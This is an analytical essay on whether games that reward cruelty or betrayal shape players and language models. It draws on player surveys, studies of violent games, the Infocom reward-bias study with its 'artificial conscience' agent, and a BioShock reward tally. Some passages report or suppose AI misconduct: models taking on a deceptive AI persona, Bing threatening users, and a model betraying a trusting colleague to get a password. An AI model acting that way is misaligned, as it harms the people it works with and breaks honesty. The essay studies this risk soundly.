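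Gamified apps differ from games that end because their scores are attached to activities people already care about. Nguyen argues in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* that a game's goals do little harm because they are artificial and players usually keep them apart from ordinary life. A player who collects green tokens for points has no deeper feelings about them that the score could replace. On Twitter, the score is attached to conversation, and people already had their own reasons for talking to each other, such as friendship or finding out the truth. To chase likes instead, they have to change what they want from conversation.

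Nguyen also describes how Disney ranked its hospitality staff by speed. Productivity rose, but so did the injury rate. The workers called the system an "electronic whip" and said they couldn't help being motivated by it. He thinks gamifying language lessons may be less harmful, since learning vocabulary is a fairly simple goal. Publishers Weekly's review of his 2026 book, *The Score*, reports the same contrast between games, where keeping score encourages creativity, and institutions, where it distorts values.

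On this account, rewarding something innocent, such as walking, can still do harm. A harsh story that rewards betrayal and then ends could be safer than a cheerful app that, every day for years, counts something people care about. Some games fall in between. The daily bonus in *New Horizons* affected a family's plans, and an achievement badge stays on a player's public profile after the story is over. Nguyen's best evidence concerns rankings rather than commercial games, so he gives a reason to expect this difference but doesn't measure it.

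### How often players choose cruelty

*You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (Lange, 2014) surveyed 1,067 people about games that let players be good or evil. People who play such games only once mostly choose to be good, while those who play again often save evil for the second time.

| Playthrough | Good | Neutral or case by case | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 59% | 39% | 5% |
| The first of several | 63% | 27% | 9% |
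| The second | 16% | 35% | 49% |

The top row adds up to 103%, but the unrepresentative sample is a bigger problem. Lange found her respondents through Twitter, a Reddit community and a gaming blog. They were 88% male, and only 1% said they left games unfinished, which is not typical of players in general. The results are best treated as describing keen players. They may also write most of the walkthroughs and forum posts, but the survey didn't cover this.

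Developers' counts cover many more people. BioWare's *Mass Effect* games are space adventures in which players choose much of the dialogue, with "Paragon" choices being kinder and "Renegade" choices harsher. Petitte, in *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers* (2013), reports that nearly 65% of players preferred Paragon outcomes and that almost 4% shot Mordin, a scientist on their own side. In the 2021 re-release of the series, only 4% let their crewmate Tali be exiled, according to Windows Central's *The Mass Effect Legendary Edition stats prove gamers are softies at heart*. But 68% punched a journalist rather than answer her questions, according to Thumb Culture's *Mass Effect Legendary Edition Infographic Shows Our Common Choices*.

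A former BioWare designer tweeted a much higher figure, 92% Paragon. KitGuru's *Over 90 percent of Mass Effect players chose the Paragon path* reports his later comment that this figure might date from soon after release, before many people had replayed the game. That would fit Lange's finding that evil playthroughs usually come second. The 65% figure is better for *Mass Effect 3* because BioWare published it.

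Player statistics from *Baldur's Gate 3*, a fantasy role-playing game, seem at first to show the opposite. Players can choose a murderous character called the Dark Urge, and 15% did, according to Push Square's *Baldur's Gate 3 Reveals Utterly Ridiculous Player Stats for One Year Anniversary* (2024). The story normally forces this character to kill Alfira, an innocent bard. Yet PC Gamer's *Larian drops new Baldur's Gate 3 stats and you're all monsters* reports that more of her killers were playing as other characters. According to Full Cleared's *Larian marks three years of Baldur's Gate 3 with new player stats*, Alfira died 2.62 million times, and Dark Urge players accounted for 48% of those deaths.

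That leaves about 1.36 million deaths that the story didn't require. But if the Dark Urge share was still 15%, those players killed her, on average, about five times as often as everyone else. The figures also don't show what percentage of the other players killed her, or how many did it by accident.

None of these figures shows that players ignore rewards, because the kind choice often brings the larger reward. Most of Lange's respondents seemed to find the good path the most rewarding. In Tali's case, all three ways of clearing her name also earn her loyalty. *Fable* is a more useful example because one respondent said evil made "a LOT more cash" there. Peter Molyneux, who led its development, said only 10% of players took the evil path.

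Money, however, is only one kind of game reward. In Lange's survey, 82% of respondents said the story was their main motivation in these games, and many replayed them to see what they had missed. New scenes are a reward too, and they seem quite effective at getting people to try cruelty after they have finished the story as a hero.

All of these are role-playing games. They are closer to visual novels than *Civilization* is, but the figures don't apply to every text adventure. If betraying Wick is the only way to get the key, everyone who finishes the game has betrayed him, so the percentage of players who did is not evidence of what they wanted to do.

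### Guilt, and ways of avoiding it

Players sometimes mind what they do in a game. In Lange's survey, 43% had refused to commit some act in a game. Many wouldn't harvest the Little Sisters, the children in *BioShock*, and others wouldn't set off the nuclear bomb in *Fallout 3*. But 31% said they had never felt guilty about anything they did in a game.

Ahn, Grizzard and Lee (2021), in *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?*, say that research has consistently found that immoral acts in games can make players feel guilty. In their own experiment, each participant controlled a character portrayed as either moral or immoral. The less moral a character seemed to the players, the less they attributed its behaviour to themselves, so people who play a villain may see its acts as the villain's rather than their own.

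Psychologists call the wider process moral disengagement, which means suspending one's own moral standards. *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt* (2021) groups the methods into making the act look better, playing down one's responsibility or the harm done, and blaming the victim. A player might say that handing over Wick served the greater good, that the game left no other way to get the key, or that smugglers deserve prison. She might also say that Wick isn't real, which is not an excuse because it is true. One of Lange's respondents likewise said, "It's a game… not reality."

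*It's Double Edged* (2019), a study of adolescents, describes an earlier experiment in which players who knew the game better reported less guilt and more enjoyment. Repeated play may have dulled their guilt, but people who found the game upsetting may also have been less likely to keep playing.

Other research supports Sicart's claim that players bring their values with them. Across several studies cited in *Design Bioethics* (2021), most players said they chose much as they would in real life, and their moral values predicted their choices. Tampere University's *Moral Judgements in Play* summarises a study in which 186 people answered a questionnaire about their moral values and then played quests that tested those values. Their choices reflected their moral background. But the link isn't always strong. *It's Double Edged* mentions a study of *Mass Effect* fans that measured several kinds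 of moral concern and found that only concern about care predicted their decisions.

The game's design also has some influence. Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality* reports research on morality meters, which show players a score for how good or evil they have been. Players mostly ignored the meter when the right choice was obvious, but it could sway them when the choice was morally ambiguous. If other rewards work the same way, ten points would do little to persuade a player who is sure that betraying Wick is wrong, but would matter more to one who can't decide whether Wick deserves protection.

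### Whether the behaviour carries over

Research on what games do to people has concentrated on violence. *The Effects of Reward and Punishment in Violent Video Games* (Carnagey and Anderson, 2005) came closest to testing rewards. Participants played one of three versions of a racing game, which rewarded violence, punished it or contained none. Rewarding violence increased hostile feelings, aggressive thoughts and aggressive behaviour, while punishing it increased only hostile feelings. The reward seemed to matter as well as the violence, but the study measured only short-term effects in a laboratory. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) later reanalysed the wider body of experiments on violent games and concluded that those experiments overstated the short-term effects on feelings and behaviour.

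Long-term studies find very small associations between violent play and later aggression. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. After adjusting for each person's initial aggression and the other factors the studies had measured, they found that one standard deviation more violent play predicted about 0.08 standard deviations more physical aggression later. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 samples with about 21,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.059, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in aggression. The better studies found smaller effects.

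These two estimates are different statistics, but they are close enough to show that the dispute is about how to interpret a small association. Prescott and colleagues treat it as a real effect of violent games, whereas Drummond and colleagues think it is too small to support a meaningful link. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) fixed their analysis in advance, used official ratings of the games' violence, and asked carers about the behaviour of 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. They found no association between violent games and aggression.

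There is also some evidence that games can do good. Greitemeyer and Mügge (2014) combined 98 studies with 36,965 participants and found that prosocial games, in which players help others, increased helpful behaviour and reduced aggression. They also found that violent games had the opposite effects, but later researchers have disputed this, so the prosocial result needs some caution too. In an experiment with 241 participants, a game designed to persuade was more persuasive when its procedural rhetoric was stronger. This supports Bogost's claim that rules can change minds, at least when the designer intends them to.

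People therefore probably don't generally adopt whatever a game rewards as a norm for life outside it. Many players avoid the cruel option, some of those who take it feel guilty, and any lasting effect of violent games on aggression is probably small. But the long-term studies measured exposure to violence rather than what the games rewarded, so a game that rewards killing could count the same as one that punishes it. They also provide very little evidence about betrayal or hoarding, which tempt players in a visual novel much more often than physical violence tempts most people in their own lives.

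## Why a model might copy what games reward, and why it might not

A person who opens a game already has values from the rest of her life, whereas a language model gets its habits from training. So the finding that most players stop following a game's norms when they stop playing is poor evidence about whether a model would learn them.

### The case for worry

The argument that models will copy what games reward goes like this:

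1. To predict text well, a model has to learn which acts tend to follow which situations.
2. Game writing often pairs wrongdoing with success and seldom with remorse.
3. In an unfamiliar, dramatic situation that post-training didn't cover, a model tends to do what its pretraining makes likely.
4. So a model that has read a lot of game writing is more likely to do wrong in such a situation if wrongdoing would pay.

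Premise 1 is close to a description of pretraining. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe the training text as a stock of characters and plots that a model uses to continue a conversation. For example, love triangles are common in fiction, so a suitable prompt will get a model to play the rejected lover. They warn that a model playing a role can still do real harm if it has access to email or a bank account.

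Premise 2 is a claim about quantities. The walkthrough for the invented prison scene fits it because it lists the betrayal of the smuggler Wick next to a +10, but the forum comment by the player who hesitated does not. Only counts of real games and real game writing can show which is more typical.

There is some evidence that a text can affect a model by pairing an act with success, even if it never recommends the act. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this with a good norm rather than a bad one. Their synthetic documents described institutions that considered animal welfare and got better results, but never told the model to care about animals. A small model trained on about 3,000 of these documents scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the first model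 also saw far more relevant text. The documents also claimed that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures, and ordinary game walkthroughs make no comparable claim about AI systems.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) supports Premise 3. It suggests that a Claude model misbehaved in a fictional test because it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. But games would be only one influence on what the model did next. It was also trained on novels, court reports and advice columns, in which people who betray their friends often regret it.

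### Self-fulfilling misalignment

The best-known argument of this kind is self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that when science fiction and AI research predict that AIs will deceive or attack people, models trained on that text become more likely to do so. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but says the mechanism is probably real. He finds it suspicious that models misbehave in ways that people had already described online. The writers may have predicted correctly, or researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, but the writing may also have helped to cause the misbehaviour.

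Transformer reports that during training, a Claude model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's experiments, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

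Both cases depend on the text being about an AI, because the model's prompts also describe it as one. If the sentences had said that a German innkeeper answers in German, we would have little reason to expect the chatbot to do the same. Tice and colleagues found that extra text about misbehaving AIs made models behave worse, which is strong evidence for Turner's idea. But most game writing is about players and the heroes they control, so evidence like this applies to games only if models also imitate human characters.

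Language models copy characters from their training text to some extent. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. They think models make such mistakes because the assistant is partly built from the human characters in its training text. Text adventures may give a model another reason to copy the player's character, because they address the player as "you", as developers' instructions to an assistant often do. Researchers could test this by training one model on a scene written in the second person and another on the same scene in the third person, then comparing their behavior.

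### The case against

People who doubt the danger can accept that a model learns a great deal about betrayal from games. Their argument is about what it does with that knowledge:

1. A model learns who acts and in what kind of text, so a player's conduct need not attach to the assistant.
2. Knowing what wrongdoing looks like helps a model recognise and refuse it.
3. Post-training selects the character that speaks, and developers try to select an honest and helpful one.
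4. So game writing can widen the range of characters a model can portray while leaving the assistant's conduct much as it was.

What a model writes depends on the kind of text it is continuing. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated the words as part of a programming file and completed the file instead of writing a poem.

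But the separation between speakers isn't perfect. In another of their tests, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, a dice problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and a plan to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. When asked to continue it, the model wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model behind it typically showed no such preference. The assistant's preferences had thus affected the user's words. The worry about games depends on influence in the opposite direction, from the player to the assistant, which this test doesn't show.

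It is also unclear whether an assistant would copy the player. Marks and colleagues cite research in which patterns of activity linked to chatbots and to non-player characters, which the computer controls, often appeared while a model was acting as an assistant. In the prison scene, that would make the assistant more like the warden, who responds to whatever the player types. The warden sets a bad example, but counts of reward bias would miss it because they cover only the player's acts.

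The best evidence that knowledge helps comes from research on abusive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic text but also produced more of it. The researchers then steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from the direction that represented toxicity. Up to a point, models trained on more 4chan text became less toxic under steering than those trained on less. Li and colleagues suggest that when a model has been trained on little abuse, its representation of abuse overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so it is hard to suppress one without damaging the others.

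This result supports only part of the premise. The extra knowledge made the models worse at first, and helped only after somebody had decided to steer against toxicity. A developer won't steer against handing over a friend for a key if it never occurs to them that this is a problem. Abuse is also easy to spot in a single sentence, whereas "tell warden about Wick" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what Wick did for the player.

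The claim about post-training is the most important of the three because it could hold even if the other two were false. Context may matter here, as it did with the insecure code. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act rather than to bully. Likewise, a model that earns points for betraying Wick in what is clearly a game may just learn to play well.

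Later training can also erase what a model learned earlier. The advantage that Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave their model disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-tuning, which is training on requests and good responses. If something taught deliberately fades that easily, what a model learns from games by accident may fade too. However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents after pretraining, and something that recurs throughout pretraining might last longer.

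The selection of a character may also be incomplete. A conversation can draw a model into a role its developers never intended, as happened in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users. Marks and colleagues raise a stranger possibility they call "narrative agency". A model might simulate a whole story around the assistant, perhaps one in which a helpful character later becomes corrupt, as in *Breaking Bad*. No one could tell this beforehand from the assistant's character.

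### When a situation might be a game

The two sides can agree about what a model does when a text is plainly a game or plainly not one, but the cases in between are harder. Shanahan and colleagues use the game Twenty Questions to illustrate how a model handles such uncertainty. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object. The researchers think a model handles its own role similarly, keeping several possible characters open and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

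Suppose a model working in an office needs a file, and a colleague who trusts it has the password. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the model assigns a 10% probability to this being a scene from a game and 90% to its being ordinary work. If it would betray the colleague 60% of the time in a game and 1% of the time in ordinary work, the overall rate of betrayal is (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.069, or about 7%. If the prompt also mentions a vault and a rival, and the probability of a game rises to 50%, the rate becomes 30.5%.

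Game writing could raise this rate by making betrayal more likely in scenes that the model takes for games, or by making the model quicker to take a scene for a game. Neither would change what the model does in work that it recognises as work. Post-training could lower the rate by getting the assistant to behave decently even when a situation looks like fiction. However, the sum treats the model as a pure predictor, which an assistant may no longer be after post-training.

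### Whether a model can put a game down

Nguyen's account of play explains how a person can fight for green tokens during a game and then put them away in a bag. His test for such a goal, which Camp quotes, is whether a person can drop it "without doing significant damage" to her lasting values or identity. The test assumes that she has lasting values and that they stay in the background while she plays.

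A model that only reads about games doesn't adopt a player's goal, so it has none to give up when the game ends. It can predict that a player will betray Wick without itself trying to get the key. Training a model on its game score is different, because the changes to the model remain after the game ends. The basic training procedure also has no equivalent of a player's wanting a good struggle more than a win.

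A model may still keep what it learns from a game within games, because training could make betrayal more likely only in prompts that resemble the game. It might then play ruthlessly but help someone honestly with a tax return. *Games Unlike Life* (Nguyen, 2023), a reply to Camp, argues that games are distinctive in how they regulate which reasons carry over between the game and ordinary life. People usually have plenty of signs that a game has ended, such as friends getting ready to leave. A model has to infer this from its input, and it may treat an office task with a target and a running score as part of a game.

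It is also unclear what a model would return to after a game. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a pretrained model has no voice of its own apart from the roles it plays, though they are unsure how far this holds after post-training. If developers have trained a stable assistant character, it could help keep game behavior from carrying over, as a player's lasting values do. Researchers can test whether the behavior carries over without settling what a model is. They could train a model to win a game by betrayal, make the setting less and less like the game, and record where the betrayals stop.

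### Results that would decide the matter

The two sides part on four questions:

| Question | Favours worry | Favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| How common is rewarded wrongdoing in games? | Many games reward or require it, at no later cost to the player | Wrong acts usually cost the player something, or kindness pays as well |
| How much of this text do models read? | Training data contains many scripts and walkthroughs that present wrongdoing as a routine step | Little game text gets into the data, or most of it treats the acts as wrong |
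| Does reading it shift conduct? | The assistant treats people worse outside games, even after post-training | The model portrays villains better, but the assistant acts as before or refuses more reliably |
| Does learning to win carry over? | A model trained to win by betrayal also betrays people in unrelated work | The betrayals stop when the game does |

If reading doesn't change a model's behavior, it hardly matters how many games reward cruelty or how many walkthroughs the model has read. But a model trained by playing games could learn from points alone that betrayal helps it win, and carry that lesson over to other settings, even if every walkthrough were removed from its training data. One reader of the Transformer article, a science fiction writer, made a similar objection to Turner's idea, arguing that an AI could seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, whatever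 stories it had read.

An assistant might also be honest in plain office work but treacherous when the same task involves a vault and a rival. Both sides would then be partly right, and the danger would depend on how often real work looks like a game.

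## How often interactive fiction rewards cruelty, betrayal and hoarding

Anyone with access to a game's source code can count how often the game rewards wrongdoing. Most publishers keep their code secret, but the source files of Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s, had resurfaced by 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues used them to make the first large measurement of reward bias.

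### How the researchers marked the games

A group of students learned ZIL, Infocom's programming language, and spent six months reading the code of twenty-five games. They marked 3,712 places where the player's action matters morally. Transcripts would have shown only what players happened to try, while the code also covers acts that few players would think of, such as attacking a frosted window with a weapon.

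Every mark has a valence (good or bad), a target (the player's character, or anyone and anything else) and a degree from 1 to 3. These are some of the examples that guided the students:

| Degree | Bad for others | Bad for the player's character | Good for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Killing or torturing a person | Dying | Saving a life |
| 2 | Stealing, injuring someone, killing an animal | Risking death | Helping someone altruistically |
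| 1 | Lying, trespassing, frightening someone | Getting drunk, gambling | Feeding a piranha |

A failed attempt counts one degree lower than the completed act, so attempted theft gets 1. Two annotators separately labelled the same 42 scenes and agreed on the valence and target every time, and on the degree 95% of the time. People can therefore apply the scheme consistently, though that doesn't show the scheme is a good one.

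The examples include neither betrayal nor greed. In the invented prison scene, informing on the smuggler Wick would probably count as harm to him, at degree 1 or 2, but the mark wouldn't record that he had trusted the player. Obtaining the key might even count as mildly good, because the examples list transactions among the good acts. Filling a trophy case with treasure is probably not wrong under this scheme unless the treasure belongs to somebody. The study is therefore a much better guide to violence and theft than to betrayal or hoarding.

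### Four kinds of reward bias

Hendrycks and colleagues describe wrong acts that earn points, wrong acts that go unpenalized, good acts that earn nothing, and penalties that are out of proportion. In one case, the penalty for torture is no larger than the penalty for ruffling some leaves. Unpenalized acts can do a lot of damage. In *Border Zone*, a spy story, the player can escape a pursuer by tipping over a street vendor's cart, which makes dozens of people fall but doesn't change the score.

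A game's score alone can make it seem more indifferent to wrongdoing than it is. In *Ballyhoo*, which takes place at a circus, a player who tries to take a blind guard's sunglasses gets the reply "You can't, since that would be blind theft." The researchers class this as an attempted theft that goes unpunished, although the game prevents it and jokingly calls it theft. A model that learned only from the score would get zero for the attempt, as it would for any other useless command, and would miss the refusal in the text.

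### One rewarded act in six

The researchers then followed expert walkthroughs, which take a direct route to each game's maximum score. In these walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The students marked an act as immoral if it was bad *pro tanto*, meaning bad in some respect, even if something else outweighed that. Breaking a window counts as damage to property even when it helps the player avoid a disaster. They also marked a scene if it was morally relevant under any one of five traditions, from utilitarianism to the law. The share of rewarded acts that a sensible person would condemn, all things considered, is therefore probably lower than 17.2%.

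The researchers describe rewards as "anticorrelated with moral behavior", but to show this they would also need to know what share of the *unrewarded* actions were immoral. If that share were also 17.2%, rewards would be uncorrelated with morality, and if it were 30%, rewarded actions would be immoral less often than unrewarded ones.

The count also treats a lie the same as a murder, and a one-point reward the same as a twenty-point one. It leaves out rewards such as new scenes and better endings unless they come with points. One route through a game also can't show whether the player could have earned the same points without acting immorally, although the researchers say their walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts.

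Five of the games had no score for a program to learn from, so Hendrycks and colleagues added their own points for exploring and solving puzzles. This probably didn't inflate the result much, because the walkthroughs for those five games contain about half as much wrongdoing as the others.

The games also vary widely. The researchers added up the degrees of the wrong acts in each walkthrough, then averaged the totals over five starting points in the game. *Zork II* scores 37.6 and *Zork I* 34.0, but *Zork III* scores only 3.6. The detective story *Deadline* scores zero. Its code offers plenty of opportunities to behave badly, and the researchers' programs found them when playing it, but the expert needed none. The 17.2% average is therefore a poor guide to any particular text adventure, and a worse one to a visual novel written thirty years later.

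### An artificial conscience

The study also tested whether a program could act more decently in these games without playing worse. Hendrycks and colleagues started with Yao and colleagues' agent, in which GPT-2 suggests commands and a second network estimates their value in points. They added a third model, which they call an artificial conscience, trained on everyday moral judgements. Each command was put to this model as a sentence beginning with "I", and the model estimated how wrong the action was. If that estimate passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the command's estimated value, which in practice ruled it out.

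The agents played every game from five starting points, with at most 100 commands per attempt. In the table, wrongdoing is again the sum of the degrees, and progress is the share of the remaining points that the agent won.

| Player | Wrongdoing | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with an untrained second network | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Agent trained on the score | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| The same, with the artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
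| The same, with the students' own marks as its conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The artificial conscience reduced wrongdoing by 39% with almost no loss of progress, even though the model behind it answered only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions correctly. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 64%, but its tables don't support that.) Using the students' marks worked far better. When the researchers deducted half a point for each marked act instead of banning it, the reduction was smaller, and wrongdoing fell only to 1.26.

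The first two rows are the most useful for the dispute about games. Training on the score quadrupled the agent's progress but raised its wrongdoing by only about 14%. Most of the bad behaviour was already in the commands GPT-2 suggested, and much of it was pointless. For each percentage point of progress, the trained agent did about six times as much wrong as the expert.

But the agents won less than 4% of the available points, so they never reached most of the scenes where wrongdoing earns points. The experiment doesn't show whether a player with a perfect conscience could finish these games, though the walkthroughs suggest that such a player would have to give up some points in most of them. TextQuests, a later test for newer language models, reuses the students' annotations.

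### Counting violence in console games

The best count from later commercial games covers violence. In *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, Haninger and Thompson (2004) randomly sampled 81 console games rated suitable for teenagers in the United States and played each for at least an hour. Of these, 73 (90%) rewarded or required injuring characters, and 56 (69%) rewarded or required killing. Characters died in 77% of the games, at an average of 122 deaths an hour, according to Innovations Report's *Teen-Rated Video Games Loaded With Violence*.

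These percentages aren't directly comparable with the much lower 17.2%, because Haninger and Thompson counted games that reward violence at least once, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues counted individual acts. The category "rewarded or required" also combines games that give a bonus for killing with games that can't continue until the player has killed somebody.

Violence isn't always wrongdoing, either. Andrea Phillips, a game designer, observes in Strange Horizons that many big-budget games don't let the player attack good characters, and that anyone the player can kill "was bad to begin with". This bothers her more than the killing does, because she thinks it teaches players that whoever stands in their way is evil. She adds that even *Mass Effect*, which is famous for its moral choices, makes players shoot a few hundred opponents before they can compromise with anyone.

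Psychologists often treat stories that justify violence as aids to moral disengagement. In *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory*, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen disputes this because he doubts that such games misrepresent a wrong act. If the invaders in a story really are about to destroy the city, a player who shoots them hasn't deceived herself. His objection also applies to the Infocom study, where a killing in self-defence may still get a bad mark.

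### Affection scores and moral meters

Nobody appears to have repeated the Infocom study with visual novels, and it would be harder to do. Each character has a separate affection score, so a single choice can have several effects. Suppose the player lies to one classmate to spend the evening with another, gains 3 points with the second, and loses none with the first because she never finds out. An annotator could reasonably call this a rewarded betrayal. If the first classmate later discovers the lie and her route closes, whether the betrayal was rewarded depends on which ending the player wanted.

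Endings are also hard to classify. A cruel choice in a visual novel often opens scenes that a kind player never sees, so an annotator would have to decide whether a tragic ending punishes the player or gives her more of the story to read.

Moral-choice meters seem easier to audit because the game labels the acts. *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war, has a score called Karma. The game notifies players whenever they gain or lose Karma, and the score affects how friendly other characters are, according to The Conversation. This gives even a selfish player a reason to do good deeds. But players can also gain money by giving up a good reputation. Shafer describes a choice between destroying a town in return for an apartment and a large sum of money, and saving it for the sake of the people who live there. Most of the 75 players in *Mirrored morality* (2012) chose morally in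 this game.

In an experiment on morality meters that Neuroscience News reported, researchers used a simple visual novel to compare three kinds of meter with no meter. They were studying players' decisions, so the results can't show what commercial visual novels usually reward.

Some games reward virtue instead. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) describes *Ultima IV*, an early computer role-playing game with scenarios that test the player's compassion, honour and humility. It contrasts these scripted tests with *Papers, Please*, a game about a border inspector in which the ethical stakes emerge gradually from the game's systems. Phillips's example is *Journey*, where the button that would normally fire a weapon makes a light shine for other players. Players can't talk to each other, but they found ways to help and to share what they knew. These games are well known and were chosen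 because they are unusual, so they show only that a game can reward virtue and still succeed.

### Paid choices and accumulation

Story apps for phones can charge players real money. *A Serious Game for Introducing Software Engineering Ethics to University Students* (2019) describes a commercial storytelling platform where players buy "diamonds" to advance the platform's own stories, while stories written by users are free. The game it presents is a free story on that platform about Rose, a software engineer who faces ethical dilemmas from Monday to Friday. The sixth episode is one of several endings, depending on how well the player's choices matched the profession's code of ethics.

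Rose's story rewards good conduct, but diamonds could easily discourage it. In a scene where the player has let a friend down, for example, apologising might cost 15 diamonds while walking away is free. Someone auditing points and endings might find that the apology leads to a happier story and conclude that the game rewards kindness. A player with no diamonds would learn that being kind requires them. There is very little published evidence on how often apps charge for the kinder option, and the platform's fee for unfolding a story isn't evidence that they do.

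Interactive fiction rewarded accumulation long before people played it on phones. In *Zork I* the player collects treasures, in *Cutthroats* they salvage a sunken fortune, and in *Hollywood Hijinx* they find hidden treasures to claim an inheritance. None of this is obviously hoarding, which implies keeping things that one doesn't need or that other people do, since a treasure in an abandoned cave, for example, has no rightful owner.

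The designer Jonathan Blow has a different complaint about collecting. In a talk reported by Boyer and Alexander (2007) in *MIGS 2007*, he grouped collectables, achievements and new pieces of story together as "scheduled rewards", and asked designers to consider whether anyone would still play their game without them. In his view, *World of Warcraft* teaches that cleverness and skill don't matter, only the number of hours a player puts in. He offered no measurements to support this opinion. A count of immoral acts would miss this lesson, because killing imaginary monsters for better equipment wrongs nobody.

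### What mercy costs in *BioShock*

*BioShock* (2007) is a shooting game rather than interactive fiction, but players have recorded its rewards in enough detail to add them up. It takes place in Rapture, an underwater city whose founder preached pure self-interest. The player buys special powers with a substance called ADAM, which comes mainly from the Little Sisters, girls whom the city's scientists have altered. A huge guardian called a Big Daddy protects most Sisters, and the player must kill him before choosing whether to "harvest" the Sister, which kills her, or rescue her, which turns her back into an ordinary child.

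A player's tally, *Bioshock* (2015), counts 21 Sisters in the game. Harvesting one yields 160 ADAM and rescuing one yields 80. After every third rescue, the player finds a teddy bear with a gift of 200 ADAM and some other items. A hint guide, UHS's *ADAM and EVE Tips*, gives the same prices. Three harvests therefore bring in 480 ADAM and three rescues 440. Over the whole game, the main policies work out like this:

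| Policy | ADAM from the Sisters | ADAM from gifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest all 21 | 3,360 | 0 | 3,360 |
| Rescue 3, harvest 18 | 3,120 | 200 | 3,320 |
| Rescue 18, harvest 3 | 1,920 | 1,200 | 3,120 |
| Rescue all 21 | 1,680 | 1,400 | 3,080 |
| Rescue 20, harvest 1 | 1,760 | 1,200 | 2,960 |

In BioShock, a player who spares every Little Sister earns 280 ADAM less than one who kills them all, a difference of about 8%. The player who earns the least spares twenty Sisters and kills one. Killing her brings in an extra 80 ADAM but forfeits the last gift of 200.

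The game has rewards besides ADAM, though. Five of the gifts contain powers that players can't get anywhere else, including one that hypnotises Big Daddies. UHS suggests rescuing three Sisters early to get that power and then harvesting the rest, which costs only 40 ADAM. Gene Koo notes in *Choice and Freedom in Bioshock* (2007) that rescuing every Sister also earns the game's most valuable achievement. Gamepressure's *BioShock* says another achievement requires at least 18 rescues. It also warns players not to kill a character called Sander Cohen in one part of the city, because that would make three more achievements unobtainable.

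Critics have drawn three different conclusions from these rewards. In Click Nothing's *The problem of what the game is about* (2007), the designer Clint Hocking argues that the rules favour self-interest, since a player who rescues the girls ends up with less even in the long run. He found this effective because it made him feel a cold detachment from the girls, but he thought the story spoiled the effect by forcing players to help another character, whatever philosophy they had chosen. Koo thinks the designers tilted the rules in favour of mercy, perhaps because they foresaw an outcry about slaughtered children. Blow thinks the two policies bring such similar rewards that the rules make the choice meaningless, even though the story presents it as important.

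Hocking is right about ADAM, Koo has a good case if the powers and achievements are counted too, and Blow is right that the gap is small. The missing 280 ADAM matters less if the player would not have spent it. One reader replied to Hocking that he had finished the game with a few hundred ADAM left over and valued the extra powers more.

Ken Levine, who led the game's development, seemed untroubled by the near-tie. In GameBanshee's *BioShock Interview*, he says he is happiest that players treat the choice as a moral one and not only as a calculation. He describes a journalist who spent two nights on the couch after harvesting a Sister in front of his fiancée. The happier ending for merciful players is weak evidence of what the designers believed. Levine says in TechRadar's *BioShock's Ken Levine* that multiple endings were the one thing the publisher really pushed for, and the thing he liked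 least.

The table also assumes that the player kills Big Daddies, which don't attack unless the player attacks first. Justin Keverne argues, in Critical Distance's summary, that the real moral choice is whether to attack these enslaved guardians for personal gain. If he is right, the merciful player has also killed many times for ADAM, and the game rewards merciful and cruel players alike for doing so.

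The sequel, *BioShock 2*, keeps the same basic trade-off. UHS's *What rewards can I get for rescuing little sisters?* calculates that rescuing every Sister still yields slightly less ADAM than harvesting them all, and concludes that the good ending is almost the only tangible reason to rescue them.

### Required, unpunished or better paid

People say all of these games reward wrongdoing, but they may mean any of three patterns. A small change to the prison scene can turn one pattern into another.

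If telling the warden about Wick is the only way to get the key, the game *requires* the betrayal. A player can refuse only by giving up the rest of the story. Much of the 17.2% is probably required wrongdoing, because the experts who wrote the Infocom walkthroughs avoided most unnecessary wrongdoing. Many of the teen-rated games probably require killing, although Haninger and Thompson's figures don't separate these from games that only reward it.

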